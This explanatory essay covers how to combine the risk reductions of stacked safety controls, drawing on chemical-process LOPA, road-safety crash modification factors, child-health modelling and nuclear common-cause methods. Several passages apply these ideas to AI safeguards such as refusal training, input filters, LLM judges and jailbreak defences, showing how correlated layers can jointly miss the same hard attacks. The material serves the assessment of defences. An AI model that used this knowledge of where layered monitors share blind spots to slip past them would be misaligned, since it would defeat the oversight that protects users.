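# Combining the risk reduction of stacked safety controls

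## Residual risk and the arithmetic of several controls

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could do. Road engineers build a refuge island and a raised median at the same crossing. A company that sells access to an AI model may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type, and use a second model to check the answers. Each safeguard usually has its own estimate of how much risk it removes, and eventually someone wants a single estimate for the whole stack.

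Suppose one control cuts the risk of a harm by 60% on its own, and another cuts the same risk by 50% on its own. Together they cut it by 80%, provided the second control keeps its percentage effect when the first is in place. If the risk starts at 100 units, the first control removes 60 and leaves 40, and the second removes half of those 40, leaving 20. The percentages can't be added because the second applies only to the risk left by the first. Adding them here would give 110%, which is impossible because controls can't remove more risk than there was. Gross (2013) makes the same point in *Estimating Combined Effect of Multiple Treatments*, a webinar for American road engineers, with a slide that reads "20% + 20% ≠ 40%". Two treatments that each cut crashes by 20% leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them, a 36% reduction.

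The 80% figure depends on that condition. If the 50% control mostly stops things that the 60% control already stops, the pair does barely better than 60%. If it is strong where the 60% control is weak, the pair does better than 80%. So the pair achieves at most 80% as long as the 50% control works no better on what the 60% control misses than it does overall.

### Terms

The *baseline risk* is the expected harm, or the number of harmful events, before any of the controls acts. The *residual risk* is what remains after one or more of them have acted. One definition in *residual risk*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, is "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, separates the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the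 risk left after the user adds more. The distinction is worth keeping because "the residual risk" in the example above could mean either the 40 left after one control or the 20 left after both.

The baseline needs the same care. If the evaluators measured the 50% control while the 60% control was already running, the 50% applies to the remaining risk, and the combined reduction is exactly 80% without further assumptions. If they measured it against the original 100 units, the 80% figure assumes that the control would also remove half of the 40 units left by the 60% control.

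In safety-critical industries, a named "risk owner" either accepts the residual risk or spends more on reducing it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case supports this decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea from British industrial practice to advanced AI. Its framework gives developers the option of assigning a probability to each claim in the argument and combining the probabilities into an overall estimate.

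A *layer* is one of several stacked controls that guard against the same harm. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful events it fails to stop when tested alone. Its *conditional miss rate* is the share it fails to stop among events that earlier layers missed. The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful events that every layer misses. Under *independence*, one layer's failure does not change the probability that another fails, so each layer's conditional miss rate equals its miss rate, and the joint miss rate is the product of the miss rates.

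Miss rates weight all events equally, although some are more harmful than others. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems, expresses the expected loss from a technical failure as the product of three factors: the probability of the failure, the probability that it leads to harm despite the controls, and the expected severity of that harm. Most controls reduce the second factor, but a cap on the refunds that an AI agent may issue would reduce severity. With a joint miss rate of 1%, 10% of the expected harm remains if the missed events are ten times as harmful as the average event.

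### The chain rule

For three layers in sequence, write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the events that layer 1, layer 2 and layer 3 miss. Then

P(M₁ and M₂ and M₃) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂).

The vertical bar means "given". The joint miss rate equals the miss rate of layer 1, times the miss rate of layer 2 given that layer 1 missed, times the miss rate of layer 3 given that layers 1 and 2 both missed. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any layers as long as something reaches each of them.

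Some real counts show why the rule holds. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several automatic checks on a labelled set of actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. Some of the checks were "judges", language models that read the proposed action and return a verdict. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560, or about 59 actions, and 29 of these were the same. So 59/560 of the bad actions got past one judge, 29/59 of those got past the other, and the product is 29/560, or 5.2%. The number of actions that the first judge misses always cancels in this way, which proves the rule.

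The same counts show that a control's plain miss rate is sometimes close to its conditional miss rate and sometimes far from it. Each judge alone misses 10.5% of actions, but it misses about 49% of those the other judge has missed. Multiplying the plain rates predicts a joint miss rate of 1.1%, or around 6 actions, but Yang counted 29. In another pair, a layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of actions, about 75, and only 7 of those also got past a judge that missed 10.5% alone. The judge's conditional miss rate was therefore about 9%, and multiplying the plain rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.4%, close to the observed 1.3%. Nobody in Yang's experiment was adapting attacks to the checks, so these figures don't describe how the controls would perform against a determined opponent.

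People confuse the chain rule with the independence assumption because both multiply probabilities. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) factors the residual error of an AI pipeline into the chance that a draft is wrong, the chance that a gate of fixed rules passes the wrong draft, and the chance that a validating model then accepts it. The paper describes this as "the conditional chain rule, not an independence assumption". It also gives a case where a conditional rate follows from theory and needs no measurement. If a sound checker covers a property, no error that violates the property can pass, so that factor and the whole product are zero. This does not hold for errors of clinical judgment that no rule encodes.

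*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses the multiplicative form for extinction risks. It gives the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone. The paper points out that halving any one of the three halves p, but equal absolute cuts can have different effects. With invented values of c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1, p is 0.01; taking 0.1 off c lowers p by 0.005, while taking 0.1 off g lowers it by only 0.002.

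All this assumes that work on one layer doesn't change the other layers' conditional rates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they did not model interactions between layers, and give the example that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

Reordering the layers changes their conditional miss rates but never the product of those rates. The credit each layer gets therefore depends on its position in the sequence, which causes trouble in practice.

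### Controls on the same pathway and on different pathways

Controls often cover only some of the paths to harm, whereas so far we have assumed that every harmful event must get past every control. Suppose a risk of 100 units reaches people by two paths, 60 units by path A and 40 by path B. One control halves the harm on path A only, and another halves the harm on path B only.

| | Path A | Path B | Whole risk |
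|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Path A control only | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Path B control only | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Both controls | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The path A control has a factor of 0.7 and the path B control a factor of 0.8, both measured against the whole risk. Multiplying them gives 0.56, or 56 units, but the true residual is 50. Multiplying by 0.8 subtracts only a fifth of the 70 units left by the path A control, which is 14, while the path B control still removes its full 20. Multiplication can therefore understate a reduction as well as overstate it. Adding was a mistake in the opening example, but it is correct here, where reductions of 30% and 20% of the whole risk total 50%.

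If both controls instead act on path A, each halving the harm there, path A falls from 60 to 15 units, path B stays at 40, and 55 units remain. Each control has a whole-risk factor of 0.7, and multiplying the factors gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or 49 units. The error has changed sign, and the product now understates the remaining risk. The product of whole-risk factors is correct when at least one of the controls cuts every pathway in the same proportion, and otherwise only by coincidence.

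The sound procedure is to multiply conditional rates within each pathway and add expected losses across pathways. As Srivastava notes, the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses on each pathway, even if the pathways depend on one another, provided no loss is counted twice.

Road-safety engineers have long had to deal with this, because most measures affect some crashes and not others. They use crash modification factors (CMFs), the numbers by which a measure multiplies expected crashes. Gross tells them to multiply two factors only if both apply to the same type and severity of crash, and gives the example of a crossing with 2.2 expected crashes a year, of which 0.2 involve a pedestrian. A refuge island has a factor of 0.54 for pedestrian crashes, and a raised median has a factor of 0.68 for all crashes. If each keeps its percentage effect, pedestrian crashes fall to 0.2 ×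 0.54 × 0.68 = 0.07 and the others to 2.0 × 0.68 = 1.36, a saving of about 0.77 crashes a year. Gross's slides instead add the money value of the separate savings, 0.09 and 0.7 crashes, which counts a small part of the pedestrian benefit twice.

The word "independent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. *Applying Multiple CMFs*, from the Texas Department of Transportation's manual, treats two factors as independent when they do not overlap in crash type or severity, such as a pedestrian signal and a left-turn phase at a neighbouring junction. These controls act on different pathways. Independence as defined earlier applies to layers on the same pathway, and means that they do not tend to miss the same events.

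### The running example and five positions

Suppose a system with three layers on a single pathway faces 1,000 equally harmful attempts. Tested alone, layer 1 has a miss rate of 0.10, layer 2 of 0.20 and layer 3 of 0.30, so on their own they would miss 100, 200 and 300 attempts respectively.

These tests don't show how many attempts get past all three layers, because they count each layer's misses over the same 1,000 attempts without recording how the misses overlap. The number could be anywhere from 0, if no attempt gets past all three, to 100, if layers 2 and 3 also miss every attempt that layer 1 misses. Under the chain rule, the combined miss rate is layer 1's rate of 0.10, multiplied by layer 2's miss rate on those 100 attempts and by layer 3's miss rate on the attempts that the first two layers both miss. The overall rates of 0.20 for layer 2 and 0.30 for layer 3 may be poor substitutes,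 because they come from all 1,000 attempts, and the attempts that reach a later layer may well be harder to catch than average.

Often nobody has measured the conditional rates. Gross calls developing factors for combinations of road treatments "expensive and not feasible for all combinations", and the number of combinations grows quickly, with ten controls making 45 pairs and 120 triples. Nobody contests the chain rule, but there is disagreement about what, if anything, may replace the conditional rates when they are missing.

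The estimated crash reduction from the same three measures can range from 35% to 60%, depending on how their effects are combined. TxDOT's *Examples of Applying Multiple CMFs* applies four methods to three hypothetical crash modification factors, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.80. Counting only the strongest measure leaves an estimated 65% of crashes. Adding the reductions leaves 40%, multiplying the factors leaves 49.4%, and multiplying them with an adjustment for overlap leaves 63.2%.

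On stacks of layers like the one in the running example, there are five positions:

1. Multiply the miss rates as though the layers were independent, the calculation that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the arithmetic behind layering; 6 of the 1,000 attempts get through.
2. Start from the product and correct it for *common-cause failure*, the failure of several layers from one shared cause, as Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, does with an added term for the probability of such a cause.
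3. Credit the stack only with what holds under any dependence between the layers, which is that the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest miss rate, here 100 attempts in 1,000.
4. Run the *assembled stack*, all the layers together as deployed, and count what gets through, as Yang recommends.
5. Give no combined figure, and argue from the evidence for each layer, much as Srivastava's method records what each control has shown in testing and produces no composite risk score.

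## The case for multiplying residuals

If the three layers of the running example are independent, layer 1 lets 100 of the 1,000 attempts through, layer 2 misses a fifth of those 100, and layer 3 misses 30% of the 20 that are left. Six get through. As a formula, let E be the share of the risk that a control removes on its own and R = 1 − E the share it leaves, its *residual*. Then

combined reduction = 1 − (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ),

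which for the three layers is 1 − (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30) = 99.4%.

Multiplying residuals is appealing partly because anyone can redo the calculation by hand. The order of the layers doesn't change the result. Starting with layer 3 leaves 300 attempts, then 60, then 6 again. Every residual lies between 0 and 1, so their product does too, and the combined reduction can never exceed 100%. Readers who doubt an input can also easily see how much it matters. If layer 3 misses 60% of attempts instead of 30%, the answer doubles from 6 to 12.

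The better argument for multiplying residuals is that the product is exactly right when the layers are independent, so anyone who wants a different figure has to say how the layers depend on each other. A defender of the product can fairly ask for evidence of that dependence before moving the figure up or down. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because the attempts that reach a later layer may well be the ones that are hard to stop.

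### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical engineers have multiplied in this way for about thirty years, using a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA) that has rules about what they may multiply. Several companies developed LOPA separately and compared their versions at a conference in 1997, and a textbook followed in 2001. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a conference paper co-written by two of the method's originators, says engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses by now.

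Each analysis covers one cause and one consequence, for example a failed pressure control that leads to a burst distillation column. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides, sets out the steps:

1. The analyst judges how bad the consequence would be, and the severity fixes a target, the highest frequency that the company will tolerate. In the slides this is 0.00001 a year for an event that kills one person and 0.000001 a year for one that kills several.
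2. The analyst estimates the *initiating event frequency*, which is how often the cause occurs. The slides put the failure of an ordinary control loop at once in ten years, or 0.1 a year.
3. Each layer that could stop the event gets a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it doesn't work when something calls on it. This is the industry's version of a miss rate. Its inverse is the *risk reduction factor*, so a layer that fails one time in 100 has a factor of 100.
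4. The analyst multiplies the initiating event frequency by all the probabilities of failure.
5. The analyst compares the result with the target. If the result is too high, dividing it by the target gives the risk reduction still needed.

Suppose the control loop fails 0.1 times a year. An operator who responds to an alarm fails one time in ten, a separate automatic interlock fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. Then

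0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year,

or one burst column in 100,000 years. That just meets the target for an event that kills one person. It is ten times too frequent for an event that kills several, and the company would need another layer with a risk reduction factor of at least 10. Often this is an automatic shutdown system, and Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes how the missing risk reduction becomes the probability of failure that such a system has to achieve.

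Many engineers do the same calculation with credits, one for each factor of ten. The three layers have 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 credits, which means a reduction by a factor of 10,000. Adding the credits is correct because they are exponents of ten. Bridges and Dowell, who helped write the textbook, cite this sum in their paper as a reason not to buy software for it.

The inputs are deliberately coarse. In Purdue University's table, a shutdown function of the lowest grade fails between 1% and 10% of the time by definition, and analysts credit it as though it failed 10% of the time. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* describes LOPA as using conservative rules for making and combining estimates. Bridges and colleagues call the result an order-of-magnitude approximation, so the difference between 6 in 1,000 and 9 in 1,000 is too small to matter.

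### Independence as a condition of entry

A safeguard doesn't enter the multiplication just because it exists. Purdue University's slides give four tests for an *independent protection layer*:

- Specificity: engineers designed it to prevent the hazard in question.
- Independence: it depends neither on the initiating event nor on any other layer that gets credit.
- Dependability: it reduces the risk at least tenfold.
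- Auditability: people can check that it still works.

AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* has a shorter list, which requires a layer to be effective, auditable, and independent of both the initiating event and the components of other layers.

These tests remove a lot of credit. In the running example, only layer 1 would pass the dependability test, because layers 2 and 3 miss 20% and 30% of attempts. The estimate would then be that 100 in 1,000 attempts get through instead of 6. One of Purdue University's examples is a distillation column with the same initiating event as the calculation above, a control loop that fails once in ten years. In the analysis, the relief valve gets its factor of 100, but a control-system interlock and the operator get no credit. The result is 0.001 a year against a target of 0.00001, so the column needs a further hundredfold reduction. If the interlock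 and the operator had each been given a factor of ten, the column would have met the target on paper and no further protection would have been installed.

Bridges and colleagues count two ordinary control loops as independent only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. The loops may share only the backplane, the board that the cards plug into. A work team counts once per scenario, however many of its members might step in. Bridges and colleagues have also seen companies enter a shutdown system with two sensors, two valves and one shared processor as two independent systems. This lowers the calculated probability of failure, although the equipment is the same and a processor fault would still disable all of it.

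They call independence the most important of the rules, and they don't let analysts apply a discount when it fails: "If the IPLs [independent protection layers] are not independent, LOPA cannot be used." The analyst then has to use an event tree or a fault tree, diagrams that trace combinations of failures. Before multiplying under these rules, an engineer must argue, for each pair of layers, that they don't share a way of failing. This requirement is the main thing that AI developers could take from the chemical industry.

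The condition applies to the initiating event as well as to the layers. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a heated water pipe in Houston that loses power about once a year. The pipe freezes only if the weather is also freezing, which happens about one week a year, or 2% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.02 freezes a year, or one every fifty years. But freezing weather causes some power failures. If it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze about once a year, and the product would be too low by a factor of fifty even though both inputs were accurate.

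Checking components can miss this kind of dependence. One technician can miscalibrate several separate sensors, and Bridges and colleagues complain that standards for shutdown systems leave such errors out of the calculation. Two AI judges could run on different models and still miss the same actions. Yang found the overlap between two judges by counting the misses they shared, but the four tests do not explicitly require this kind of evidence.

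### Roads and child health

Road engineers use the same product under looser conditions. According to TxDOT's *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)*, multiplication is the most common way to combine measures because it appears in the Highway Safety Manual, the standard American reference. The Federal Highway Administration's *Investigation of Existing and Alternative Methods for Combining Multiple CMFs* points out that the manual cautions that the product may overstate the combined effect, and leaves engineers to judge how far the measures depend on each other.

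Official guidance conflicts on when to multiply. TxDOT allows it only for factors that are independent, which it defines as affecting different crashes. FHWA tells engineers not to multiply factors for different crash types, even when the treatments are independent, and to apply each factor to its own crashes instead. Read literally, the Texas manual permits multiplication in exactly the case where the federal guide rules it out. The federal guide is right because reductions on separate pathways add, as the two-path example showed earlier.

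Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, calls multiplying residuals the method of *common residuals*. In *Problems in determining the optimal use of road safety measures*, Elvik (2014) states that the method assumes each measure keeps its percentage effect whatever other measures accompany it. Three measures with residuals of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 then leave 0.21 of the accidents, a 79% reduction. He also applies the method to a national programme for Norway, which averaged 236 road deaths a year from 2006 to 2009. Adding the separate effects of the measures he considered, each at its best level of use, gives 164 deaths prevented, while multiplying the residuals gives 120.

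Elvik says that the combined effect cannot be greater than 120. That limit holds if the measures do no more than overlap, but two measures that strengthened each other could exceed it. Overlap is the likelier problem in his programme, which includes speed cameras, more police enforcement of speed limits, and in-car systems for controlling speed. He notes that once every car has such a system, the cameras and extra enforcement have no further purpose, but multiplying the residuals would still include the full percentage reduction for both.

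The formula can also help explain a fall in injuries that has already happened. Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, estimated that 982 people would be killed or seriously injured in 2010 on the long-term trend, and that the number would have been 1,059 without highway safety treatments. The residual for those treatments is 982/1,059, or 0.927, and multiplying it by the residuals of the other factors gives a combined effect. They admit that nobody can rerun history without one of the factors, and call their estimates educated guesses at best. *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects* did test the formula against the few available road studies, and found them consistent with common residuals but equally consistent with a more cautious formula.

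Governments and aid agencies plan child health programmes with the Lives Saved Tool, a computer model that estimates how many deaths a package of health measures would prevent. Walker, Tam and Friberg (2013), in *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, start from 10,000 deaths from diarrhoea. A vaccine that is 50% effective and reaches 50% of children cuts these to 7,500. A second measure with the same effectiveness and coverage then cuts the remaining 7,500 to 5,625. The tool applies each measure only to the remaining deaths to avoid counting a saved child twice.

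The method paper, by Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover (2011), in *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, shows where the residuals come from. Suppose that coverage of oral rehydration salts, a treatment for diarrhoea, rises from 25% to 50%. The salts are 93% effective, and 95% of diarrhoea deaths are of a kind that they can prevent. The reduction is

0.93 × (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.93 × 0.25) × 0.95 = 28.8%.

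The division is needed because current death rates already reflect the 25% of children who get the salts, so the new coverage acts on a smaller baseline. If zinc tablets reduce the same deaths by 25%, the two together reduce them by 1 − (0.712 × 0.75) = 46.6%. The tool multiplies only within one cause of death and then weights each cause by its share of all deaths, following the procedure for separate pathways described earlier.

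In another example from Winfrey and colleagues, the credit for each measure depends on its place in the order. A rotavirus vaccine alone cuts diarrhoea deaths by 30.6%, and the vaccine, salts and zinc together cut them by 62.9%. The tool credits prevention before treatment, so the vaccine gets its full 30.6 points, or 48.6% of the total reduction. If the vaccine came last, it would act only on the deaths remaining after the salts and zinc, and its share would be about 26%. The tool's rule is a reasonable convention, but a ministry would be wrong to read the 48.6% as a property of the vaccine alone.

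Multiplying residuals also assumes that whether a child gets one measure is independent of whether they get the other. In the example with 10,000 deaths, suppose the same half of the children get both measures and the other half get neither, as could easily happen where some villages have a clinic and others don't. If the two halves start with equal numbers of deaths, deaths fall from 5,000 to 1,250 in the covered half and stay at 5,000 in the other, so the total is 6,250 instead of 5,625. If each measure reaches the half that the other misses, the total is 5,000.

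Walker and colleagues cite three studies that compared the tool's estimates with measured changes in child deaths, and they report close agreement in all three. The studies covered community trials in South Asia, insecticide-treated bednets in Africa, and a health project in Mozambique. These results are encouraging for the model as a whole but are weaker evidence for multiplication. The bednet trials centred on a single measure, and a forecast of total deaths can be accurate because an error in the combining rule offsets another error.

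### Ten layers and long lists

Multiplying residuals gives the most impressive result, and depends most on the assumption of independence, when there are many layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability is 10%, and the nine extra techniques add no protection. A single technique that failed 1% of the time would then fail a tenth as often as the whole stack.

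The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, but each technique's test results would be the same in both cases. For the lower figure to hold, the tenth technique must still stop 90% of the cases that got past the other nine. If the techniques are independent, there is only one such case in a billion, so nobody will collect enough of them to check. Dung and Mai also argue that many actual alignment techniques, which are methods for getting AI systems not to cause harm, would fail under some of the same conditions.

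Weak controls have the same effect if the list is long enough. For twenty controls that each cut a risk by only 20%, multiplying the residuals gives 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2% of the original risk. Errors in the inputs also compound. If ten layers each miss twice as much as they did in tests, the product is too low by a factor of 1,024. Road authorities deal with this bluntly by limiting the number of factors. TxDOT allows at most three, and an FHWA webinar (2025) suggests two or three.

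The list of factors can also grow long in the chemical industry. Some companies let analysts include, besides the layers, the chance that a leak ignites, the chance that someone is nearby, and the chance that the person dies. Bridges and colleagues say that analysts whose result is too high are tempted to "cook" it by adding such factors. For example, the burst column's frequency of 0.00001 a year is ten times the target for several deaths. Multiplying by 0.1 for ignition, 0.5 for someone being nearby and 0.5 for death reduces the result to 0.00000025 a year, well below the target, without making the plant any safer.

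Defenders of multiplying residuals blame the inputs. Bridges and colleagues hold that the arithmetic is valid if analysts follow the rules, and under their tables all three added factors would equal 1. The ignition probability is 1 when equipment breaks under high pressure, because the break can damage wiring and cause a spark. The probability that someone is nearby is 1 if the operator answers the alarm by going to the column. The probability of death is 1 for an unprotected person in an explosion. With these inputs the product is still 0.00001, and the column still fails.

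They are as strict about the layers. A relief valve usually has block valves on either side, which technicians close for maintenance and sometimes forget to reopen. Several companies found that the relief valve itself failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, and that a block valve had been left shut about 1% to 4% of the time. An industry committee therefore set the combined probability of failure at 10% until a site proves by independent audit that it makes this mistake less than 0.5% of the time or installs something more reliable. In the burst-column calculation, that change alone raises the frequency tenfold, to 0.0001 a year.

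This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, since any method would go wrong with an invented factor. But many companies lack the discipline it describes. The originators themselves say that analysts often pick values from a list without validating them for the plant. Plants also report only about two near misses for each accident, while Bridges and colleagues would expect between 20 and 100, so most of the records that could correct a bad value are missing.

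The reply also doesn't apply to Dung and Mai's case, where each of the ten techniques fails 10% of the time. The inputs are accurate, but the product can still be wrong by a factor of a billion. A defender could answer that the tenth technique's input should be its failure rate on whatever gets past the other nine. That is correct, but it is the chain rule, and it gives up the main convenience of the plain product, which is being able to test each layer alone.

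## The case for correcting the product for shared failures

Engineers can still test each layer alone if they then adjust the product for the layers' tendency to fail together, usually with one extra number. They expect to need this adjustment because the first layer stops mostly the easy attempts, so the second layer faces harder ones than it did in its test. This can happen even when nothing is broken and neither layer affects the other.

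### Hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the size of this effect for NASA. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the computer take a majority vote among the results. Eckhardt and Lee give each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on it. They treat the teams' programs as a random sample from that population. On any single input, two programs then fail independently, and both fail with probability θ². Averaging over the inputs gives

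joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the average miss rate of one program tested alone, so its square is the plain product. The product leaves out the variance, which is never negative.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts are easy and a layer misses 1% of them, while the other 100 are hard and it misses 91% of those. It misses 9 easy attempts and 91 hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 10%. A second layer of the same kind also misses 10% when tested alone. But in the stack it receives only the 100 attempts the first layer missed, 91 of them hard, and it misses about 83. The joint miss rate is 8.3%, while multiplying the two miss rates gives 1%. The formula gives the same joint rate, 0.1² + 0.0729 = 0.0829.

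Adding more layers doesn't help much. With three layers, 75 attempts in 1,000 still get through, and with ten, 39 do. Dung and Mai's ten techniques would therefore fail together 3.9% of the time if they faced this mixture of easy and hard cases, which is much closer to the result for perfect correlation than to the result for independence.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if difficulty is the same for every input that can arise. They illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The coins have nothing in common except the condition. Eckhardt and Lee think constant difficulty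 is unlikely in most applications, and they point out that anyone who multiplies average failure rates implicitly assumes it.

Multiplying failure rates can greatly understate the risk of a shared failure even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs would fail together about 6 times in a million, and multiplying their failure rates gives a figure about 145 times too low. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would improve on a single program by more than five orders of magnitude, but under the difficulty model the improvement is about two. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution because nobody had data for a real one, so the illustration shows how large the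 error can be but not how large it usually is.

Layers that fail independently are not necessarily strong, either. If an attacker learns to send only the 100 hard attempts from the example above, every attempt is equally difficult, so the two layers fail independently and the product, 0.91² = 83%, is exactly right. An evaluator who could tell hard attempts from easy ones in advance could also get the right answer for all 1,000 by multiplying within each group and adding the results, as one does for separate pathways. Usually, though, nobody knows which attempts are hard until a layer has missed them.

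The model also assumes that the same attempts are hard for every layer, which may not be true of a text filter and a human reviewer. If an attempt can differ in difficulty between two layers, and the layers fail independently on any given attempt, their joint miss rate is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. When each layer is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the product overstates the joint miss rate. The case for correcting upwards therefore depends on roughly the same attempts being hard for both layers. That is plausible for two language models reading the same text, but less so for a language model and a limit on how many requests a user can send.

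### Failure correlation

Few people know the distribution of difficulty, so most corrections replace it with a single number. The failure correlation, φ, does this for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The identity holds regardless of why the layers fail, because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation. When φ = 0, it gives the plain product. In the example with 100 hard attempts, φ is 0.81, and 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.09 gives the same 0.0829 as before. Yang's two judges, which shared 29 of their 59 misses, have a φ of about 0.43.

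In the running example, layers 1 and 2 together let through 20 attempts in 1,000 if φ is 0, and 56 if φ is 0.3. Even when φ is 0.3, layer 2 is still worth having, since it stops 44 of the 100 attempts that layer 1 misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that positive correlation shrinks the gain from another layer but doesn't remove it as long as that layer stops anything the first one misses.

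A given φ distorts the estimate far more when the layers are strong. A φ of 0.1, which most people would call a weak correlation, raises the joint miss rate from 0.25 to 0.275 for two layers that each miss half of all attempts. For two layers that each miss 1%, it raises the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00109, which is about eleven times as high. The combined figure for strong layers therefore depends heavily on a correlation that testing each layer separately can't measure.

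φ is also easy to misread. It can reach 1 only if the two layers have equal miss rates. Layers 1 and 3 of the running example miss 10% and 30% of attempts, so their φ can be at most 0.51. A φ of 0.5, which may sound moderate, would mean that layer 3 misses about 99 of every 100 attempts that layer 1 misses. The identity also applies only to layers that judge the same input. If one layer rewrites the prompt before passing it on, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, the other judges a different input.

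With three layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all three miss together. Three layers that each miss half of all attempts can have φ = 0 in every pair and still all miss together a quarter of the time, or never, while the product of their miss rates is one eighth. Eckhardt and Lee raised a related doubt about an earlier software model that used a correlation factor. They questioned whether one coefficient could capture the chance of a shared failure, which probably varies from input to input.

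### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers ran into shared failures early, because reactors depend on duplicate pumps, valves and sensors. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, reviewed their methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of the simplest came from an engineer named Fleming, who was assessing the risks of gas-cooled reactors. He split a component's failures into those that it suffers alone and those whose cause also takes out its twin. The *beta factor*, β, is the shared fraction. For two layers that each miss with probability p,

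joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two layers each miss 1% of attempts and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the joint miss rate is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, whereas multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.0001. Almost all of the joint rate comes from the shared cause. A third identical layer would lower the rate only to about 0.001, because the shared cause defeats that layer too. For two equally strong layers, β and φ give nearly the same result; a φ of 0.1 gave 0.00109 for this pair.

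When layers have different miss rates, analysts have to choose what β is a fraction of. Suppose that in the running example a shared cause accounts for a tenth of layer 1's misses. That cause lets 10 of the 1,000 attempts past all three layers. If the layers fail independently on the other 990, about 5 more get through, for a total of 15, compared with 6 when the miss rates are simply multiplied.

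Samanta and Mitra report that Fleming and Raabe estimated β for six types of reactor component, found values closely clustered between 0.1 and 0.2, and suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of shared failures itself. The method is attractive because, if that suggestion is right, an engineer with no data on shared failures in a new system could use the β from an old one.

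Apostolakis did not accept that six similar values justified a general benchmark. Edwards and Watson asked why shared failures should be treated as a fraction of all failures when nobody had shown that they were like the rest. Their objection matters when a team halves the faults peculiar to each layer but leaves the shared cause alone. β then rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and a team that kept using 0.10 would take credit for reducing the shared cause as well.

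Samanta and Mitra also agree with Apostolakis that the model requires failure rates over time and therefore doesn't apply to equipment that fails when called on. A safeguard that misses an attack fails in this way. Splitting misses into shared and separate ones still makes sense for AI safeguards, but there is little reason to use a β of 0.1 taken from reactor parts.

### The geometric mean

A rule from the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an assessment of accident risks at American nuclear power plants, needs no data on dependence at all. Samanta and Mitra explain it with two valves that an operator wrongly leaves closed after maintenance. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities. If they are as dependent as they can be, it is the smaller of the two probabilities, since both errors can't happen more often than either one does. The study's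 analysts took these as the lower and upper limits and, in ordinary cases, used the geometric mean:

joint miss rate = √(product × smallest miss rate).

For the running example, this is √(0.006 × 0.1) = 0.024, so about 24 attempts in 1,000 get through. For two layers that each miss 1% of attempts, it is 0.001, ten times the product of their miss rates.

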